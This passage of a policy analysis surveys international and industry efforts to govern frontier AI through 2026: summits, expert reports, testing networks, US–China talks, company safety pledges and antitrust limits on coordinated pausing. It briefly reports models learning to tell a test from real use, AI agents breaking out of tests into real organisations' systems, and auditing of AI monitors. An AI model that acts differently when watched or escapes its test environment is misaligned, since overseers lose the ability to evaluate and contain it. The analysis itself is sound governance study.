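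| UN scientific panel on AI (appointed February 2026) | 40 experts | Knowledge | None | None | Experts from both, but the US voted against appointing the panel |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (first session set for July 2026) | All UN members | Exchange of views | None | None | Open to both |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2024) | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Common test methods | None | Members run the same tests and compare results | US only |
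| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Ten signatories on the first day | Protection of human rights | Binding once in force, which it was not at the end of 2025 | Members report on their own measures | US signed, China did not |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | 20 countries and the European Commission | Support for testing, warnings and oversight | None | None | Neither |
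| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Two | Warnings and stability | Political agreement; channel not working by mid-November | None | Both |
| San Francisco Declaration on supply chains (November 2026) | The US and nine partners | Security for members' AI industries | Political agreement | None announced | US only |
| UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons (extended in November 2026) | 128 countries | Restraint in war | Talks only | None | Both |
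| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed July 2025) | Open to all, on China's proposal | Access to AI, common standards | Proposal | None yet | China proposed it |

### Four summits

The United Kingdom held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration there that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul six months later, ministers signed a statement promising to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. The United States signed it, but China did not. Ministers wanted the thresholds ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the French hosts gave safety less attention and the summit produced no agreed thresholds.

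About sixty countries, including China, signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against paralysing the technology with regulation (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). A year later in New Delhi, the United States, the United Kingdom and China signed a declaration, but it was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

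The two leading AI powers have therefore twice agreed to a common text. Neither text required much beyond what they would have done anyway, so both were shallow agreements in the sense used by Downs and colleagues. The summits' more lasting products were a scientific report, which the Bletchley participants commissioned, and a network of public testing institutes, which governments announced in Seoul.

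### Reports that governments cannot veto

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and around a hundred experts contribute to it. About thirty governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominate an expert to advise on it. The government nominees comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary line by line. Bengio's arrangement makes the report faster to produce and harder to water down, but governments can more easily ignore a text they never approved.

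The first full edition, published in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence of a danger, they may be too late to prevent it. The second edition, from February 2026, reported that models had become better at telling a test from real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass and still be dangerous after release. The same edition reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report does not recommend policies. The US government supported the first edition but withheld its support from the second.

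The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country. They assess existing research and report every year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all UN members. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Each Dialogue ends with a non-binding summary by its two chairs. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with civilian AI.

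The panel said on 21 September 2026 that existing AI safeguards were "unravelling" and called for new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged experts from frontier developers and AI safety institutes to work with the panel. The panel depends on their goodwill because it cannot demand a company's test results or inspect an unreleased model.

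The panel and the report overlap considerably but have different strengths. Bengio's group can publish quickly, and it issued two short updates in late 2025 because a yearly cycle had proved too slow. The UN panel has a mandate from an assembly in which every country has a vote, which gives it a better claim to speak to governments that had no part in Bletchley. Both could make restraint easier by bringing rivals' estimates of the danger closer together. But this only works among governments that believe the reports, and the US government has kept its distance from both groups.

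### What the testing institutes learned

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. Members share methods for measuring what models can do and how well their safeguards work. They do not license models or stop their release.

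In three joint exercises the members tested the methods at least as much as the models:

1. In late 2024 American, British and Singaporean experts led a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta. It covered academic knowledge, answers in several languages, and whether the model invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. Small differences in how the institutes set up a test turned out to affect the scores.
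2. The second exercise tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Safeguards varied in strength between languages. So did the reliability of using another AI model to grade the answers, which means that people still have to check the grades.
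3. In 2025 the institutes turned to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led those on cyberattacks. The participants concentrated on how to run such tests and drew few conclusions about the models.

These results are modest, but any agreement that uses a capability threshold will need them. Suppose certain duties begin once a model can solve half of a set of hacking tasks, and a particular model has a 10% chance of solving each task on a single attempt. An institute that allows one attempt per task will record a score of about 10%. An institute that allows ten independent attempts, and counts a task as solved if any of them works, will record about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The same model would then be below the threshold in one country and above it in another. To apply the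 threshold consistently, the parties would have to agree on the number of attempts and many similar details.

China is not a member of the network, so the network cannot settle such details between the United States and China, the two states that matter most for restraint. American and Chinese officials planned to compare testing practices outside the network.

### A treaty about human rights

The Council of Europe was founded in 1949 to protect human rights, and countries outside Europe can join some of its treaties. Its convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. When Computer Weekly published *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, the signatories were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU.

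Members must protect privacy, equality and human dignity throughout an AI system's life and make sure someone oversees the system. They must assess and reduce the harm AI could do to human rights, and offer a remedy to people whose rights an AI system violates. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each state decides how far to apply them to other companies, including frontier developers that sell to the public.

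The convention exempts national security activities, provided that the state respects international law. The analyst Nick Reiners pointed out that the convention would therefore not affect Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. A government could also use the exemption to keep a secret frontier AI programme outside the convention.

The convention's members have to report on what they have done, but they face no sanctions for failing to comply and can leave by giving notice. For this reason, lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird doubted that it would have much effect. It lets a victim's own courts and government do some of the enforcing, which suits harm to individuals, such as discrimination in hiring. The convention would do much less to prevent an accident with victims in a hundred countries.

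The convention takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It had not met that threshold by the end of 2025. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the convention can take effect without the countries that matter most. Andorra, Iceland, Moldova, Norway and San Marino, none of which has a frontier developer, could bring it into force by themselves.

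### The call that Finland and Norway led

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal during the UN General Assembly in New York. AI agents had recently broken out of tests and into the systems of real organisations. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish presidency published, the signatories make three requests:

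1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

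The signatories depend on others to carry out much of the first request. A company can commit to testing its own models, but only governments can require its competitors to do the same. The European Commission, which signed the call, already has some power to do this because it enforces the EU's AI Act against developers that sell in Europe. Most of the other signatories would have to pass new laws, which would reach American and Chinese developers only through the products they sell abroad.

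Early reports differ on how many countries signed. The Finnish presidency's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. That matches the published names, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) gives 22 countries, apparently by counting leaders. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries and the Commission. The 20 countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

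The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were absent. Stubb said he wanted the United States and China to join eventually and thought some safeguards would serve both countries' interests. He preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but InfoCom reports that he left its form open so that governments suspicious of the UN would not reject the whole idea. Støre wanted the G7 and the G20, two smaller groups of large economies, to take up the subject as well. The organisers decided not to ask for a pause or a slowdown.

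This made the call easier to sign, but it also left out restraint, the good that the signatories are least able to supply for themselves. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call creates no agency and defines no thresholds. It commits its signatories to very little. Its main value may be that it shows how many governments would join negotiations if the two leading powers allowed them to begin.

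### From Washington to Shenzhen

A few days after the call, Xi Jinping visited Washington and agreed with Donald Trump on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. Each government wrote its own account of that meeting, but only China published an account after the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
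|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange by November | AI dialogue, next exchange in November |
| Warnings (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI incidents |
| Name of the technology (September) | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American wording |
| Form of the November account | Interviews and remarks | A written summary |
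| Military use (November) | Humans must always take part in military decisions | Not mentioned |
| Safety (November) | Both presidents want moderate rules | The two countries should coordinate against risks and keep AI under human control |

The two governments' September accounts agree in substance and, apart from the name they use for the technology, are nearly identical in wording, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the term "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

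Trade officials run the US-China AI dialogue. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, citing China's commerce ministry, reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it as part of their economic and trade consultations. They held a first session during the talks to prepare for Xi's visit. The dialogue's leaders are therefore senior and already know each other, but the dialogue is also tied to a tariff truce that runs only until 10 January 2027, so a trade dispute could interrupt the safety talks.

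An incident channel could be very useful. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents accidentally getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Neither government has a clear way to assure the other that it did not order an attack. A phone call would help, but a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. The caller would therefore need evidence that the other side could check, such as the developer's records of its agents' actions, which the developer would have to be willing to share.

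Neither government has published a definition of an incident. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody outside the talks knew which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the channel was still not operational by mid-November, and senior officials were contacting one another directly.

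In a speech on 10 November, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to use the Shenzhen meeting to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing test methods would have been the dialogue's first technical cooperation on AI safety, but neither side announced such an exchange after the meeting.

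In a television interview on 20 November, Bessent instead announced an understanding about the military use of AI. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both phrases, which differ a good deal. A drone that picks its own target on a battlefield breaks the first rule but perhaps not the second. It is also unclear whether a person who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute has taken part in the decision.

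VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese summary, which Global Times (2026) carried, Xi calls on both countries to keep AI under human control but does not mention weapons. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put the agreement in writing. The new understanding covers more, but a government could deny having broken it, or even having made it.

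Trump's own remarks that week were mixed. He told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and, in the fuller version in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, that it would not let such regulation happen. But he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Trump then spoke to reporters of "joint guardrails" and said he would accept reasonable rules but not ones that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

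These statements are compatible if Trump objects to international bodies that could overrule the US government but not to a bargain with the one rival he takes seriously. That would allow a two-state agreement, which theory suggests is the easiest kind to sustain. His limit on cost is a bigger obstacle. Holding back the most advanced AI would mean giving up valuable products, at least temporarily, whereas a hotline or an exchange of test methods would cost almost nothing.

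The rivalry also continued despite the summit. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips. Guo Shan, an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thought a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had made talks on AI safety less likely, because Beijing could see American officials fighting among themselves and did not know whom to talk to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution was more hopeful about dialogue but told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

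### American clubs and the G20

The Trump administration objects more to shared institutions than to cooperation itself. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said in New Delhi in February 2026 that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. In September he and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, hosted the first of several G20 meetings on the subject in North Carolina. A White House official said beforehand that Washington would ask members not to create new institutions to govern AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for public trust and safety alongside innovation.

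The G20 cannot compel its members to act, but Stan argues that its wording still matters because national regulators cite it when they act at home. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, the United States holds the presidency in 2026 and has built its agenda around deregulation, energy and new technology. The leaders' summit was scheduled for 14 and 15 December in Miami, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), so there was no outcome to report as of 4 December. Trump and Xi were due to meet there for the fourth time that year.

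The United Kingdom takes over the G20 presidency next. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to negotiate a global agreement on AI and presents his country as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). This may be why he stayed off the Finnish and Norwegian list, though his government has not given that reason.

The United States prefers to work with its partners in selective groups. In mid-November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The ten countries promised to protect the supply chains behind AI and to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. The declaration covers ports, power and computer networks as well as chips. Its benefits go mainly to members, which gives countries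 a reason to join. But securing one side's supply chains does not make frontier models safer, and China may see it as preparation for a longer race. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed "closed, exclusive groupings".

Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the Finnish and Norwegian call. Joining an American technology club has not stopped these three states from supporting a UN institution.

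### China's offer and the view from poorer countries

China says the UN should have the central role in governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in that city. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The organisation would help countries coordinate their rules and technical standards and give developing countries better access to the technology. Xi Jinping promoted the idea again at the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn.

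At the 2026 conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the developing world (Asia Times, 2026). Chinese state media and commentators claimed that this had frightened Washington into holding talks. The partnerships show demand for what China is offering, but they do not amount to a working international organisation.

Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, explained that demand in an interview with the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg. She said many Western governments and campaigners first approached AI as a threat to individual rights, while developing countries wanted to discuss how it could speed up their progress after a financial crisis and a pandemic had set them back. When others raised AI safety, some developing countries asked whether safety was a way to keep the technology from them, and compared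 it to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dwan sees more agreement on safety now but calls it very new.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that forbade anyone else to build frontier models would repeat the Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal bargain. The Finnish and Norwegian call seems intended to address this concern, because it asks twice that countries in every region share in the benefits and the expertise. Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Bahrain were among the first signatories.

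China can also provide access more easily than restraint. Its developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, and an organisation in Shanghai could add training, computing power and advice. In exchange, China would gain influence over technical standards and support at the UN. The proposal might well give its members better evaluation and earlier warnings, but Chinese developers would not have to hold anything back under it. China also did not sign the call for a UN institution, although the idea fits its stated preference for the UN.

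### When one country can say no

The longest-running international talks on AI concern weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. A UN human rights expert raised the problem in 2013, and governments took it up in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

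Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Before the November conference in Geneva, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting those negotiations, and campaigners said most countries supported work towards a treaty. On 21 November the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not decide whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the agreement a significant achievement, since the talks could have ended with nothing.

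Under a consensus rule, the least willing party controls the result. If each country has a maximum level of obligation it will accept, the group can agree on nothing above the lowest of these maximums, just as a weakest-link good depends on the smallest effort. Agreement also becomes less likely as the group grows. If each country independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that none objected would be 98% with two countries but about 28% (0.99¹²⁸) with 128.

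No country can veto a majority vote in the UN General Assembly. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can work without American approval because its reports are useful to every country that reads them. Restraining countries takes more than a majority vote, because a majority that banned autonomous weapons could not make the countries that build them comply.

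Governments that wanted to ban landmines faced this choice in the 1990s, when the same consensus forum produced only weak limits. They wrote their own treaty outside that forum in 1997. More than 150 countries joined and most destroyed their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty because they did not want to give up a weapon that Russia could still use against them.

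## How far have AI developers bound themselves?

Only states can join a treaty, so its terms apply to developers through national law. When a government stays out, as the United States and China did with the Finnish and Norwegian call, its developers stay out too unless they act on their own.

AI developers can be bound in several ways. A developer can make a public pledge and stake its reputation on it. Competitors can set up an industry body to agree on good practice and monitor one another, as American nuclear operators do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Two companies can sign a contract that a court will enforce, and a large customer such as a defence ministry can write safety conditions into a purchase. An outside auditor can tell others whether a company has kept its word, though it cannot force the company to act. A single country or state can also pass a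 law without waiting for a treaty.

The frontier developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and which Amazon and Meta later joined. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the forum's fund for independent safety research and a voluntary information-sharing arrangement among members that dates from March 2025. Few details of the arrangement are public. The forum does not rank its members and no regulator backs it, so it lacks two things that may have made INPO effective. Felstead thinks developers could go further through direct deals to test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot, tell each other about near misses, pool compute for safety work, or pause development when a model crosses a threshold.

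### What twenty companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included most of the leading American developers and Zhipu AI of Beijing, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement at the same summit. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The company would use it to set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and describe the part governments and other outsiders would play in checking. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

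This is a promise of restraint that does not depend on what competitors do, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the French non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks that twelve of the twenty signatories had published by then. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern the whole process. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. Almost no company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or named a capability at which it would pause development.

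The criteria go beyond the Seoul text, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company broke 65% of its promise. The missing pause thresholds are more telling, because it is hard to show that a company failed to stop if it never said where it would. Ten months after the deadline, eight signatories had apparently still not published a document, which was the easiest part, though some of them may have considered themselves too far from the frontier to need one.

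While SaferAI graded what companies wrote, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what they did in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned eight earlier pledges, which President Biden had obtained from sixteen companies, into a detailed marking scheme and searched for public evidence on each. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Because the method gives marks only for public evidence, a company that guarded its files well but didn't disclose it would also get zero. Still, precautions that rivals can't see give them little more reason to trust a company's promise than no precautions would.

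### Anthropic rewrites its pledge

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not first put the necessary safeguards in place. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer hold back on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It instead promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of planned safety work.

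Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Whether he was right depends on how much danger each additional reckless developer adds. If one is as dangerous as two, holding back alone makes nobody safer. But if each adds its own risk, as in one version of the race game, restraint can be worthwhile even when a rival rushes. Anthropic's argument therefore requires either the pessimistic assumption that competitors would do just as much damage without it, or the claim that a careful developer at the frontier makes the others more careful.

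Either way, the episode shows how weak unilateral promises are. Anthropic dropped the pledge by publishing a new document. It paid no fine, and no customer or competitor could sue to enforce the old terms. Some critics thought less of the company, and the risk of that was all that had ever held it to the promise. The pledge had also become more expensive to keep as the company's products became more valuable, and a commitment has to hold under that pressure if it is going to matter. In Anthropic's favour, it changed the policy openly, so outsiders knew what they could no longer rely on.

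### Promises that depend on others

A developer can keep a conditional promise, of the form "we will hold back if our competitors do", without falling behind. In an assurance problem, two such promises could be enough to move both developers from racing to restraint, if each could see what the other was doing. An essay in Lawfare describes one developer's statement that it is prepared to halt its most important and lucrative products if its competitors verifiably do the same. An unconditional offer to halt would be less believable, because everyone knows how much the developer would lose by keeping it.

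The objection is that a conditional promise binds no one until its condition is met. Anthropic's condition is a significant lead, which only one developer can have at a time, so even if every company copied it, it would restrain one company at most, and none in a close race. OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, has the opposite condition: if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. Anthropic would slow down when it is far ahead and OpenAI when it is behind, but neither has to do anything when the two are level, which is when haste is most dangerous.

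Each company also decides for itself whether its condition has been met. OpenAI would judge whether a rival shared its values, and a developer that had promised to halt if others "verifiably" halted could always call the evidence too weak. Even two sincere developers could wait for each other indefinitely without breaking their promises. A treaty with a minimum-participation clause avoids this because it sets when everyone becomes bound.

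*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes such a moment for companies. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who pause similar work. They all study the danger and resume when they have met agreed safety conditions. The scheme could rely on public pressure alone, an agreement between the developers, a single auditor that tests everyone's models, or a law. A failed test is a much clearer trigger than a significant lead. But the developer has to report its own dangerous model, which would cost it sales and show its rivals that the capability is within reach. A shared auditor or a law would help most with this problem because the report would no longer depend on the company it hurts.

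### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI development. The letter does not bind the companies, because employees cannot make promises for their employers. It is still useful evidence, because people with inside knowledge described a collective action problem that they did not think their companies could solve alone.

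Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside each developer, as "embedded" evaluators.
2. The developers would coordinate the pace of their progress.
3. Countries would cooperate on the same aim.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim of pacing and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead xAI and Google DeepMind, also responded favourably that day.

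The companies thus promised the one step that each could take without slowing down, which may still have been the right place to begin. Developers that want to hold back if others do need someone to observe the work inside each other's laboratories. Embedded evaluators could do this if they could report outside the company and the company could not simply dismiss them. Evaluators who report only to management would improve the company's own safety work but give its rivals no assurance.

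The proposal for a common pace met immediate opposition. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chinese state media pointed out that Amodei also wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. *China Daily* compared the scheme to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The criticism is partly self-serving, but China has no reason to slow down too if the American companies' slowdown depends on keeping it behind.

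On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the text at length, each company will take four measures:

- monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that they do not break into other systems
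- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, stresses that all of this is voluntary. The text sets no capability threshold and does not mention a pause. Auditors are to judge whether a company's controls operate "as intended", and since the company decides what it intends, one with weak controls could pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method, so two clean reports might mean different things. Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), points out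 that many developers already had internal safety teams. For those companies, much of the Accord is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because it asks for little they would not have done anyway. The provisions for an auditor and a board committee probably go further.

It does cover Meta and xAI, which have often been less willing than Anthropic to accept outside scrutiny. It also says that turning the four measures into law may make sense as the technology develops. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who have 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

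Another American arrangement is even harder for outsiders to assess. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for government scrutiny of frontier models before release. Officials and leading companies met at the White House in early August to settle how it would work. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) found that the government was not publishing the rules, which annoyed smaller developers. The system therefore cannot reassure foreign governments that have not seen its rules.

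### When restraint looks like a cartel

Competition law (antitrust in the US) forbids rivals from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Lawfare suggests that a joint pause may be the most valuable form of safety cooperation but also the most likely to raise antitrust concerns, because it is an agreement between rivals to produce less for a time.

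A safety motive may not protect an agreement between developers from US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous, and said that argument should be made to Congress. Developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. If they lost, private plaintiffs could claim three times their damages.

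Such a claim arrived within a week of Amodei's essay. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (the owner of Grok) and Google on behalf of all such subscribers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They say that the executives' public exchange on 12 September amounted to an illegal pact, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They will have to prove an agreement, and it is not obvious that four executives made one by publicly approving of the same idea. Huamani notes that the plaintiffs do not object to companies that slow down individually. The law would then let a company slow down alone, which Anthropic had abandoned as too burdensome, but threaten the joint restraint that might have made slowing down manageable.

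Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in October AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief lobbyist had said that the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

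Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, since the two could protect them from new competitors (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to rules written by a few large companies "behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. These suspicions have some basis, because the companies that would agree on a slower pace would also profit from weaker competition.

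The more practical dispute is over how much cooperation the law already allows. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, who formerly ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, has offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the two antitrust agencies told companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Warnings about a model's vulnerabilities fit that precedent well, but agreements about the pace of development, model capabilities or release timing do not, because companies compete on these decisions.

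Felstead adds that uncertainty can deter companies even when they would win in court. The agencies' general guidelines on cooperation between competitors lapsed in 2024. Another article in Lawfare proposes that the agencies restore and update them, and say that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. That would help with joint tests and shared methods, but less with a pause. As late as mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether a coordinated slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

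Developers can therefore cooperate on research and warnings with modest legal risk, but they need a government to require joint restraint. If a law required every developer to stop at the same threshold, they would not have to agree on anything among themselves. The law could also be enforced, whereas an American court would not enforce a private contract that broke antitrust law.

### States and companies sign the same page

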